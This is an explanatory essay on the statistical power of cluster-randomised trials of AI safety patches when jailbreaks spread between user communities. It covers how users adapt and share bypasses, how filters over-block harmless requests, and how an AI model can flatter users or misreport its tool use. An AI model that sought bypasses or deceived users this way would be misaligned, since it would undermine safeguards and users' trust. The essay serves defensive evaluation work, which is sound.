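# Statistical power of cluster-randomised tests of AI safety patches when jailbreaks spread between user communities

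## What the trial tests and why spreading jailbreaks complicate it

In a cluster-randomised test of a safety patch, the company behind an AI model gives the patch to randomly chosen communities of live users and leaves the other communities unpatched. It then compares how often users in each group get help that the model should have refused. This comparison works only if users in one group do not affect users in the other, which may not hold because people share jailbreaks between communities. If the company ignores this sharing when it plans the trial, its chance of detecting a useful patch can be much smaller than it calculated.

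A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as help with a cyberattack. A patch is a change to a deployed model, or to the filters around it, meant to stop one jailbreak or a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a patch for its model Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 the company learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

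That second effect matters to people who use the model for honest work. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. By August Anthropic had reworked the filter, which reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Since patches inconvenience ordinary users, a company has good reason to find out how much misuse each one prevents.

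### Why test on live users at all

The 99% figure describes a technique and doesn't cover what people do after the filter stops them. Some give up, and others change the wording or ask around for a better jailbreak.

Developers usually measure protection with attackers they have recruited. For a later generation of its filters, Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, or deliberate attacks to test the system. Across 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability. The company also ran the filters on a month of live traffic and reported that they refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Neither figure measures how much the filters reduced the number of real users who obtained harmful help.

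A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month only. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data are old, and part of the attack traffic was reconstructed by sampling in proportion to users' votes on a public website. Weekly retraining also kept the detector close to its original accuracy. Still, a company that tests its patch only once, against old attacks, will probably overestimate how well it works. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public attack methods instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have already patched the exact prompts in wide circulation.

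Live tests can also miss faults. OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare them with everyone else. In April 2025 both the offline tests and the A/B test of a GPT-4o update looked good, but within days of release the company had to withdraw the update because the model flattered people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the A/B tests tracked measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, and lacked the signals that would have exposed the fault. A trial of a patch has to count harmful help, however the user obtained it. If it counts only uses of the jailbreak the patch targets, the patch will appear to succeed even if it pushes everyone on to a different jailbreak.

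### Randomisation, power and the trouble with individual users

The company chooses at random which communities get the patch, to avoid the bias that volunteering could introduce. Cautious communities might volunteer first, and they would have had less misuse even without the patch. The communities that get the patch form the patched arm of the trial, and the rest form the control arm.

Chance can still put more determined misusers in one arm, and the trial may then show an effect when the patch does nothing. This is a false positive, and analysts usually set their tests so that a useless patch produces one at most 5% of the time. The opposite error is to miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. A trial with 30% power misses such an effect 70% of the time, and the company may then drop a good patch, or keep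 it without knowing whether it is worthwhile.

For most product changes, a company can randomise individual users, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of people. This fails when one user's outcome depends on whether other users have the patch, which statisticians call interference or spillover. If two friends swap jailbreak techniques and only one has the patch, each affects the other's result, and the difference between their results no longer reflects what the patch does.

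Medical and school trials have long faced a related problem, called contamination. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a tooth-brushing trial whose planners worried that control pupils would hear schoolmates discuss the programme's text messages and look for something similar. In mental health research, *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles, of which only 23 measured the share of control participants who had received the treatment. The median share was 13%, and in a quarter of those trials it was about a third or more. In a patch trial, the jailbreaks that the patch is meant to stop can spread between communities, but the patch itself cannot leak to the control arm because the company controls which accounts have it.

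The most common design remedy in that review was to assign whole groups, as in a cluster-randomised trial, where every member of a group gets the same assignment. For patches, the natural group is a community of users who share techniques, such as a forum or chat server. The US National Institutes of Health guide *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials* recommends this design when researchers cannot deliver a treatment to individuals without substantial risk of contamination. Otherwise it favours individual assignment, because members of a group resemble one another. A thousand users of one forum therefore provide less information than a thousand strangers, and an analysis that ignores the resemblance produces too many false positives. Standard sample-size formulas account for this resemblance, but they assume that the groups do not affect one another.

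Often the groups in a cluster-randomised trial do not stay separate. The protocol of *Camino Verde (The Green Way)*, a trial of dengue prevention in Nicaragua and Mexico, anticipated that children from control areas would attend schools in treated areas and that mosquitoes would arrive from neighbouring households. In *Incorporating Contact Network Structure in Cluster Randomized Trials*, Staples, Ogburn and Onnela (2015) simulated infections spreading through pairs of groups, one treated and one not. When there were about as many contacts between the two groups as within them, power fell to nearly zero, though the usual formula still predicted high power.

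Randomising whole communities therefore helps only to the extent that jailbreaks stay within them. They may not on chat platforms such as Discord, where one person can belong to many servers at once. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of the jailbreaks in its collection to a first appearance on Discord.

### Four routes between two communities

No company or research group appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned user communities to a safety patch. OpenAI's A/B tests are similar, but they compare individual users and mostly track satisfaction. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared a treatment group with a control group, but the treatment was access to language models. (Of the participants with access, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.) The methods for a patch trial therefore have to come from vaccine trials and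 social-network experiments, and the worked examples are hypothetical.

Suppose a jailbreak is spreading among users of two chat servers, each with 1,000 users, some of whom belong to both. The company patches the accounts on one server for a month and counts the users on each server who get at least one harmful answer. If neither server were patched, 100 users on each would get a harmful answer, compared with 40 if both were patched. The company wants to estimate this difference of 60.

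Jailbreaks spread from the unpatched server to the patched one, which matters because patches don't stop every attempt. People on the unpatched server keep recommending the jailbreak and adding tips, so more patched users try it, and try more persistently, than if it had died out everywhere. For example, if 100 users succeed on the unpatched server and 50 succeed on the patched one instead of 40, the measured difference shrinks from 60 to 50.

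The patch also protects people who do not have it. Few users recommend a jailbreak that has just failed for them, so it circulates less on the patched server, and some people on the unpatched server who would have heard of it from there never do. Say 90 people on the unpatched server succeed instead of 100. This benefit makes the patch look less effective, because fewer jailbreaks succeed in the control arm. With both effects present, the company measures a difference of 90 minus 50, or 40. Other things equal, it needs more than twice as many communities to detect a difference of 40 as to detect one of 60.

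Then someone invents a bypass, a changed version of the jailbreak that works despite the patch. Users who have run into the patch have the most reason to look for one. When the bypass reaches the unpatched server, it will usually work there too, perhaps more reliably than the original. If five more people succeed there as a result, the control figure rises to 105 and the difference grows to 65, counting only this effect.

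In a trial with many communities, bypasses also spread from one patched community to another, which raises the patched arm's figure and shrinks the difference between the arms. This harm is real and belongs in the result, but the trial will tend to understate it, because only the patched communities have a reason to look for bypasses until the full release gives everyone one. The patched arm can therefore look better during the trial than the same users will look a few months after launch.

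Last, patched users can borrow unpatched accounts. Suppose ten people who would otherwise have given up borrow accounts from friends on the other server who never used the jailbreak. The effect on the result depends on whether the company counts accounts or people. If it counts accounts, which is what its logs record, the ten successes are added to the control arm and the difference is 110 − 40 = 70. If it found a way to count people, they would be added to the patched arm and the difference would be 100 − 50 = 50. Both differ from the 60 the company wants to measure, which is the effect of patching every account, when there would be no unpatched accounts to borrow.

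There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The first two routes are the main threat to power because they make a good patch's effect hard to detect. Bypasses and borrowed accounts can make a mediocre patch look good, which is arguably worse.

### How far the vaccine comparison goes

Vaccine researchers have already dealt with much of this. A vaccine can lower a person's chance of catching an infection and of passing it on. Similarly, a patch can make a jailbreak less likely to work for the user who tries it and less likely to spread. *Choices in vaccine trial design in epidemics of emerging infections* (Kahn, Rid and colleagues, 2018) explains that trials that assign individuals measure direct protection, the drop in one person's risk if nobody else had the vaccine. Trials that assign whole groups measure direct protection plus the benefit of reduced transmission, which is closer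 to what a mass rollout would deliver.

Individual assignment is recommended as the default for vaccine trials in an epidemic because it gives faster answers and direct protection varies less from place to place. The argument is weaker for patches. Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to Ebola to see whether a vaccine works, but a developer can run a known jailbreak against a patched model thousands of times in an afternoon. Much of a patch's direct effect can therefore be measured without a trial, but what happens among users is hard to measure any other way.

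The comparison breaks down because an infection needs a chain of contacts to spread, while one person can post a jailbreak where everyone will see it. In 2023, the website JailbreakChat listed jailbreaks for anyone to read, ranked by users' votes. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by giving any technique that is already public the full score for how easily an attacker could obtain it.

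A published jailbreak causes interference in a trial only if somebody wrote it because of the patch. Such a bypass can reach every community in the trial at once, including those with no members in common, so a planner who counts only the friendships between communities will miss it. A jailbreak that would have appeared with or without the patch affects both arms alike and only adds noise.

People also change jailbreaks on purpose, whereas viruses mutate by accident and a vaccine favours whichever variants happen to escape it. Users who see a patch block their technique can rework it with help from others. Timm and colleagues drew many of their methods from forums and chat servers where people do this. The effect of a patch may therefore fade during the trial, faster in communities with skilled members, and a result from the first week may be a poor guide to the effect in the eighth. Patched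 users can also borrow unpatched accounts, and those who matter most in the trial have a reason to, because they are looking for what the patch is meant to block. This has no counterpart in medicine, since vaccinated people cannot set aside their vaccination and would rarely want to.

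## Choosing which effect of the patch to measure, and whether a trial is needed

The share of a patch's benefit that a trial measures depends on which users the company compares, and estimates for the same patch can differ by a factor of two. The company therefore has to choose which effect to measure before it calculates how many communities it needs. It should also check whether a cheaper test would be enough.

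### Five effects from one table

In a hypothetical example, the company serves many communities that never exchange jailbreaks with one another. It gives the patch to nobody in some communities, to a random half of the users in others, and to everyone in the rest. A month later, it counts how many users per 1,000 got at least one harmful answer. These invented rates keep the earlier example's 100 successes without the patch and 40 with it.

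| Share of the community with the patch | Users without the patch | Users with the patch | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Half | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Everyone | – | 40 | 40 |

The 60 in the first row is the rate for a lone patched user when nobody else has the patch. The drop from 100 to 80 in the next column to the left is the protection the patch gives to people without it.

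Vaccine researchers distinguish four effects, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas, which the table adapts to patches. When a share c of a community has the patch, r₀(c) is the rate among users without it, r₁(c) is the rate among users with it, and r(c) is the rate among all users. The last row adds the global effect, the difference in rate between nobody having the patch and everybody having it.

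| Effect | Who is compared | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users without and with the patch in a half-patched community | r₀(½) − r₁(½) | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Indirect | Users without the patch in an unpatched and in a half-patched community | r₀(0) − r₀(½) | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Total | Users in an unpatched community and patched users in a half-patched one | r₀(0) − r₁(½) | 100 − 50 = 50 |
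| Overall | All users in an unpatched and in a half-patched community | r(0) − r(½) | 100 − 65 = 35 |
| Global | All users, with nobody patched and with everybody patched | r(0) − r(1) | 100 − 40 = 60 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect averages the total effect on users who have the patch and the indirect effect on those who lack it, so here it is ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35. The names are easy to confuse because economists use "total causal effect" for what epidemiologists call the overall effect, as Halloran, Auranen and colleagues (2017) note in *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases*.

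Gaps of this size occur in real trials. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes a trial in Senegal that assigned 20 villages to vaccinate their children against either influenza or, as a control, polio. In the second year, the influenza vaccine cut influenza by 52.8% among vaccinated children (the total effect) and by 36.0% in the whole population (the overall effect). On the same percentage scale, the corresponding effects in the table are 50% and 35%. Such a trial generally cannot measure the direct effect, because people choose whether to take part, and those who decline may differ from those who accept.

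The direct effect also depends on how many other people have the vaccine. Halloran cites a reanalysis of a cholera vaccine trial in Bangladesh in which the direct effect generally fell as coverage rose. In the neighbourhoods with the highest coverage, the vaccine no longer seemed to have a significant direct effect. Judged by that alone, it would have looked nearly useless, although its overall effect was larger there. In the table, the patch prevents 40 successes per 1,000 for a lone patched user but only 30 when half the community has it. The direct effect can't be measured when everyone has the patch, because there are no unpatched users to compare with.

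### Why a launch decision usually needs the global effect

The global effect is the difference in outcomes between giving the patch to every user, as a launch would, and giving it to none. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) describes this as the quantity that most industrial A/B tests are meant to estimate. If the company patched a random half of the users in every community, it would compare 80 with 50 and report a benefit of 30, half of what a launch would achieve.

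Running that test for longer would not help. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) simulated social networks in which people post more when their friends post more. A test that assigned individual users measured only the direct effect, because influence that travels through friends reaches both groups alike and cancels out when the company subtracts one group's result from the other's. The test's result settled early, while the true launch effect was still growing. In networks without a few extremely well-connected users, the test measured about half of the launch effect when peer influence was at half the strength that would make posting grow without limit, and about a tenth at nine-tenths of that strength. The simulation covered posting rather than jailbreaking, but the subtraction works the same way for both.

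Patching whole communities solves this problem, since the company then compares 100 with 40 and gets the global effect of 60. According to *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), this works only if clusters do not interfere with each other, and the two chat servers in the earlier example did. The global effect still has a clear meaning when clusters interfere, because it compares patching everyone with patching no one. No trial can observe either situation directly, because a trial needs patched and unpatched users at the same time.

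Incomplete coverage also causes error. The company may be unable to match some members of a chat server to their accounts, so those members don't get the patch. If it can match only half, the measured effect will not be 60. Comparing all members gives the overall effect, 35. Comparing only matched members in both arms gives the total effect, 50, provided that they are typical of the rest.

One could object that a biased test may be good enough, because the company only has to decide yes or no. Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) make this case in *When Does Interference Matter?* for online marketplaces, where customers in both arms compete for the same listings. If a change pushes bookings in the same direction whatever the state of the market, simply comparing individual customers keeps the false positive rate at or below the intended level. This comparison also has more power than a method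 that corrects the bias, partly because interference in their model exaggerates the difference between the arms.

Part of this argument carries over to patches. If a patch changes nothing, the two arms are identical however much their users talk, so comparing individual users should not produce false alarms. The advantage in power does not carry over, because jailbreaks that cross between the arms usually shrink the difference. The company also can't assume that the effect always has the same direction, since a patch may stop the original jailbreak but provoke a more reliable bypass. And if the company has to weigh the misuse a patch prevents against the inconvenience to honest users, it needs to know the size of the effect. Johari and colleagues themselves recommend correcting the bias for that purpose.

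The direct effect can overstate the benefit of a launch. Studies of COVID-19 vaccination often assumed that the direct effect was a lower bound on the overall benefit. Jia and colleagues tested this assumption in simulated epidemics and found that it holds when the vaccine and the virus stay the same, but can fail when protection wanes or the virus becomes more transmissible. A patch's protection also wanes as people find bypasses. If a bypass spreads after the launch and 70 users per 1,000 succeed instead of 40, the global effect is 30 per 1,000, which is less than the direct effect of 40 for a lone patched user.

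For the same reason, the company should specify the period over which it wants to measure the effect. For example, it can plan to measure harmful answers in the eight weeks after launch.

### What the cheaper tests can show

The cheapest test runs a fixed set of attacks with and without the patch. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports such a test of the first version of the company's filters, using 10,000 jailbreak attempts that the company generated. The filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is good evidence about the direct effect on those particular attacks.

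Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a single jailbreak that worked on every question. Unlike ordinary misusers, the participants had an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. The exercise shows people adapting to a filter, which a fixed set of attacks cannot show. But it is a poor guide to how techniques spread, because the cash prizes for the first people to succeed gave everyone a reason to keep a good technique secret.

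In shadow deployment, the company runs the new filter on live conversations and records what it would have blocked, but does not act on the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the 0.05% mentioned earlier for Anthropic's later filters, measured this way on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for the 2025 system.

This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older system refused 0.073% of queries on live traffic. Measured against that rate, the flag rate fell by about a third, whereas Anthropic's announcement gave the drop as 87%.

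A shadow deployment is a good way to put an upper bound on the harm to honest users before any of them suffer it. If the filter flags 0.05% of all queries, it wrongly flags at most 0.05%. With a separate check for harmful answers, the company can also estimate how many existing jailbreaks the filter would have caught. But users never notice a shadow filter, so the test cannot show how they would react to being blocked.

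Deployment simulation has the same limitation. A developer takes real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried it at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases to predict how often each new model would misbehave after release. Misbehaviour included producing hateful content and deceiving users about its use of tools.

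For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). The simulation was less accurate at predicting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

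A company could use the method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) to compare a patched model with an unpatched one on recent conversations. It would learn how the patched model answers the first jailbreak attempt, but not what the user would try next, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. The paper lists users who adapt to a new model as a major concern. It also gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate of a behaviour that the method can measure, and some serious jailbreaks may be rarer than that.

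The company could also launch the patch to everyone and compare the weeks before with the weeks after. This captures how users react, but misuse also changes for other reasons. Williams and colleagues found that the typical type of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Without a control arm, the company could easily mistake such a change for the effect of its patch.

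| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | How often known jailbreaks fail | New jailbreaks and users' reactions |
| Red-teaming | How long motivated people need to find a bypass | How often ordinary users succeed and how techniques spread |
| Shadow deployment | How many live queries the patch would block | Users' reactions and, without separate grading, the jailbreaks it lets through |
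| Deployment simulation | How a patched model would answer real requests | Users' reactions and very rare behaviour |
| Before-and-after comparison | The rate of misuse after a full launch | What the rate would have been without the patch |
| A/B test of individual users | Roughly the direct effect | Most of the indirect effect |

Whether the company also needs a trial depends on whether users' reactions could change its decision. Suppose it would accept the patch's false alarms in return for at least 35 fewer successful users per 1,000, and the cheap tests suggest a direct effect of 40. The company should launch the patch if it also slows the jailbreak's spread and raises the benefit to 60, but not if a bypass spreads and cuts the benefit to 30. A trial could therefore change the decision, provided it runs long enough for a bypass to appear.

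Many patches do not need a trial. If a shadow deployment shows that a patch blocks almost no honest requests, the company loses little by launching it at once. If the jailbreak gives people seriously dangerous help, it is hard to defend leaving half the communities unpatched for two months to measure the benefit. The best candidates for a trial are broad filters that target moderately harmful misuse but also block many honest requests.

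### What to count

If the company goes ahead with a trial, it can measure successful jailbreaks per user or per exchange (one request and its answer), or the share of a community that a jailbreak technique has reached.

Safety teams often report the rate of harmful answers per exchange, but this rate can exaggerate a patch's effect because people whose attempts fail may try again, which adds exchanges without harmful answers. For example, the members of an unpatched community might have 50,000 exchanges in a month, of which 500 contain a harmful answer, a rate of 1%. In a patched community of the same size, there are 400 harmful answers, and people whose attempts failed try again 30,000 times without success, bringing the total to 80,000 exchanges. The patched community's rate is 0.5%, half that of the unpatched community, although it has only a fifth fewer harmful answers.

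Dividing by users avoids this, as long as the company fixes the list of users before the trial starts and keeps everyone on it, including those who leave. It can then count either all harmful answers or the users who got at least one. A few obsessive users can dominate a count of answers, and the result could change if one of them moved to the other arm. A count of users is steadier, but someone who got one harmful answer counts the same as someone who got 500. For most patches, the share of users with at least one harmful answer is probably the better main outcome, with the number of answers reported beside it. Either outcome may be rare, which affects the sample size.

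The share of a community that a technique has reached is the most direct measure of spread. It can show whether the patch prevents take-off, in which a jailbreak spreads widely through a community instead of dying out after a few users. To measure this share, the company has to recognise a technique after people have reworded it and decide whether "reached" includes those who tried it and failed. The measure also leaves out the harm done by any other technique that replaces the original, so it is more useful for explaining a result than for deciding whether to launch the patch.

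The company also needs a threshold for harm. Cunningham and colleagues had an AI grader score each answer against a list of key details, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A threshold matters because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Two techniques the researchers tested on Claude Opus 4 cut its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. If a patch leaves only jailbreaks that produce vague or wrong answers, it has helped in a way that a count of refusals would miss.

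### Why the patch cannot grade itself

It is tempting to skip the grading and count how often the filter fires. The flag rate is available at once and costs nothing, but it mixes jailbreaks that the filter caught with harmless requests that it flagged by mistake, and it leaves out every jailbreak that got through. If a share h of exchanges are jailbreak attempts that would work without a filter, and the filter catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, then

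flag rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

successful jailbreaks = (1 − s) × h

The two can move in opposite directions. The next table covers 100,000 exchanges, including 100 jailbreak attempts that would work without a filter.

| | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | All flags | Jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 50 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Patch | 90 | 60 | 150 | 10 |
| Patch, after most users switch to a bypass | 18 | 60 | 78 | 82 |

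The patch doubles the number of flags and cuts successful jailbreaks by four-fifths. Once a bypass has spread, more jailbreaks succeed than before the patch, but flags drop almost to their old level, which could be mistaken for a return to normal.

Anthropic loosely described the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" when it announced the later filters. In the paper, the figure is the share of all queries that the system flagged, and some of those were presumably real attempts at misuse.

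A worse error can occur when the patch is itself a classifier, as many are. The company might use the patch, its newest and best detector, to search the logs of both arms for harmful answers. If 50 jailbreaks succeeded in the control arm, the patch would find about 40 there, but it would find none in the patched arm because it has already blocked every jailbreak it can recognise. It would appear to work perfectly whether the true number of successes in the patched arm was 10 or 82.

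Milder forms of this problem occur in careful work. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the filter fired at any point while the model was writing, and acknowledged that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A user whose answer is cut off near the end may already have read most of it. They also counted red-teaming attempts only from people whom the filter had refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter filter would put more people above that threshold, so successful attacks would look rarer per attempt.

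Both arms therefore need the same grader, independent of the patch, and it should judge what the user received. When a filter fires on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic often passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so a flagged request may still produce a useful answer. The company should remove any notice that a filter has fired before the conversation is graded. Otherwise the grader, whether a person or a model, could guess which arm the conversation came from and judge it more leniently.

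Large platforms already measure harm separately from their filters. YouTube uses automated flagging to find videos that break its rules, but it estimates how much of this material people see by having reviewers check the videos from a sample of views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. A patch trial could similarly have reviewers check a random sample of exchanges from each arm.

A random sample of replies would have to be very large. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.4 gave forbidden help with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two such replies. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. For example, the company could grade every exchange that a broad screening tool marks as suspicious and 1 in 100 of the rest, then count each harmful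 reply found in the unmarked exchanges 100 times. The company must use the same screening tool in both arms, and the tool must not be the patch.

The grader will also make mistakes. Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions in the public test, and 10% on one question. Mistakes that are equally common in both arms have a limited effect. For example, if 100 users succeed in the control arm and 40 in the patched arm, each only once, a grader that misses a fifth of harmful answers in both arms will count 80 and 32. The difference shrinks from 60 to 48, which loses some power, but the patch still appears to cut successes by 60%.

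Grading mistakes that are more common in one arm can create or hide an effect. Some jailbreaks disguise the model's answer so that it looks harmless out of context, and these are the most likely to get past a new filter. A grader that sees only the answer would therefore miss a larger share of successful jailbreaks in the patched arm, making the patch look more effective than it is. The company can reduce this risk by showing the grader the whole conversation and having people check a random sample from each arm, including exchanges the grader marked harmless.

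## Calculating the sample size when communities do not interact

Suppose for now that jailbreaks never spread between communities. The number of communities the company needs then depends on how large an effect it wants to detect and how much communities differ without any patch. Standard formulas give this number, and any adjustment for spreading jailbreaks has to start from it.

In this example, a trial lasts a month and measures 300 users in each community. In the control arm, 10% of users get at least one harmful answer with a jailbreak, and in the patched arm 7% do. This patch is weaker than the earlier one, which cut successes from 100 to 40 per 1,000 users. The company accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power.

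### What 300 users of one community are worth

Each user scores 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If a share π of users succeed, the variance of one user's score (the average squared distance from the mean) is π(1 − π), which is 0.09 when π is 10%. The average score of N unrelated users then has a variance of 0.09/N, so it becomes more precise as N grows.

Users of one community are not unrelated. They read the same posts and have similar interests, so each community has its own true rate, which would show up if the company could measure an unlimited number of such users. Write σB² for the variance of these true rates between communities and σW² for the variance among users within a community. The two add up to the total variance, σ². The observed rate in a community of n users then has the variance

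σB² + σW²/n

Measuring more users shrinks only the second term. Averaging over c communities divides the whole expression by c. If the same nc users were unrelated, the variance of their average would be σ²/(nc). Dividing the clustered variance by the unclustered one gives

(nσB² + σW²)/σ² = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ = σB²/σ²

The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between communities. It measures how much more alike two users from the same community are than two users from different communities. The company needs 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as many users as it would if it could randomise unrelated individuals, and this ratio is called the design effect.

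A small ρ can still produce a large design effect when the cluster size n is large. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998) gives the example of a trial of x-ray referral guidelines for doctors, where ρ was 0.019. With 50 referrals per practice, the design effect would be 1.93, so the trial would need almost twice as many patients. In the NIH guide's example of a school trial with a ρ of 0.05 and 400 pupils per school, the design effect is 20.95.

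In the patch trial, ρ is about 0.0069 in the control arm (the next formula shows why), so the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.0069, or about 3.1. A community of 300 users therefore provides about as much information as 98 independent users. A community of 1,000 provides about as much as 126, and a community of any size provides no more than 1/ρ, or about 144.

### The formula for the number of communities

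Trial planners often describe the differences between communities with k, the standard deviation of the true rates divided by their mean. k is easier to picture than ρ. With a k of 0.25, true rates range roughly from half to one and a half times the average, as Barrett, Dawson and Ortmann explain in *Interventions allocated to groups*. In the control arm of the patch trial, that range is 5% to 15%.

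By the definition of k, the variance between communities is k²π². By the definition of ρ, it is also ρπ(1 − π). Setting the two equal gives

k² = ρ(1 − π)/π

With k = 0.25, ρ is 0.0069 at a success rate of 10% and 0.0047 at a rate of 7%.

The usual formula for the number of communities comes from Hayes and Bennett, who published it in 1999. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) restate it in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. With π₀ for the success rate in the control arm and π₁ for the rate in the patched arm, it is

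communities per arm = 1 + (z for significance + z for power)² × [π₀(1 − π₀)/n + π₁(1 − π₁)/n + k²(π₀² + π₁²)] / (π₀ − π₁)²

The square brackets hold the variance of one control community's observed rate plus that of one patched community's. The terms divided by n are the chance variation among users, and the k² term is the real variation between communities. (The chance terms are very slightly too large, since they use the total variance instead of the variance within a community, but this makes no practical difference.)

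The z values determine how large the true difference must be relative to the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall below that threshold half the time. For the measured difference to reach it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The squared standard error is the sum in the brackets divided by the number of communities per arm. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of communities gives the formula without its leading 1.

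The company has to estimate the variation between communities from the trial itself. With few communities this estimate is imprecise, so a proper test requires a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. The extra community in each arm is a simple allowance for this.

Here are the numbers for the patch trial.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation, control | 0.10 × 0.90 / 300 | 0.000300 |
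| Chance variation, patched | 0.07 × 0.93 / 300 | 0.000217 |
| Variation between communities | 0.25² × (0.10² + 0.07²) | 0.000931 |
| Sum | | 0.001448 |
| Squared difference | (0.10 − 0.07)² | 0.000900 |
| (1.96 + 0.84)² | | 7.85 |
| Communities per arm | 1 + 7.85 × 0.001448 / 0.0009 | 13.6 |

The company needs 14 communities per arm, or 4,200 measured users per arm. If it could randomise unrelated individuals, about 1,350 per arm would be enough. For 90% power it needs 18 communities per arm. The stronger patch from the earlier example would need only 4 per arm. Barrett and colleagues advise using at least four per arm in any case, since a test that only ranks the communities cannot produce a significant result with fewer.

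The formula uses the same k for both arms. According to Rutterford and colleagues, this is reasonable if the effect is proportional to each community's rate, for example if the patch cuts successes by 30% everywhere. If the patch instead lowered every community's rate by three percentage points, the patched communities would have a lower average rate but vary as much as the control communities, and the trial would need 17 communities per arm instead of 14. Assuming the same ρ in both arms gives 15. These differences are small, but they could matter to a company that can only just find 14 communities per arm.

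### Why larger communities soon stop helping

A company can usually measure more users in each community easily, but this only partly makes up for a shortage of communities. In the example, nearly two-thirds of the variance already comes from differences between communities, and measuring more users does not reduce that part.

| Users measured per community | Communities per arm | Users measured per arm |
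|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 1,850 |
| 100 | 23 | 2,300 |
| 300 | 14 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| No limit | 10 | No limit |

Increasing the number of users per community from 100 to 300 reduces the number of communities needed per arm by nine, whereas increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces that number by only one and requires the company to grade the exchanges of 89,000 more users per arm. As a rough guide, adding users helps little once a community has several times 1/ρ users, because 1/ρ is the size at which chance and real differences between communities contribute equally to the variation in their results.

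If the number of communities is fixed, power therefore has a ceiling. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that some trials with a fixed number of clusters are not feasible, however many individuals each cluster contains. With five communities per arm, the power of the patch trial never gets much above 50%, even with a million users in each community.

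The company can check for this in advance by multiplying ρ by the number of users per arm that a trial of unrelated individuals would need. If the product is larger than the number of communities available per arm, the trial cannot reach 80% power. Here the product is 1,350 × 0.006 (an average of the two arms' values of ρ), or about 8. Adding the extra community and rounding up gives the 10 in the last row of the table.

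### When successful jailbreaks are rare

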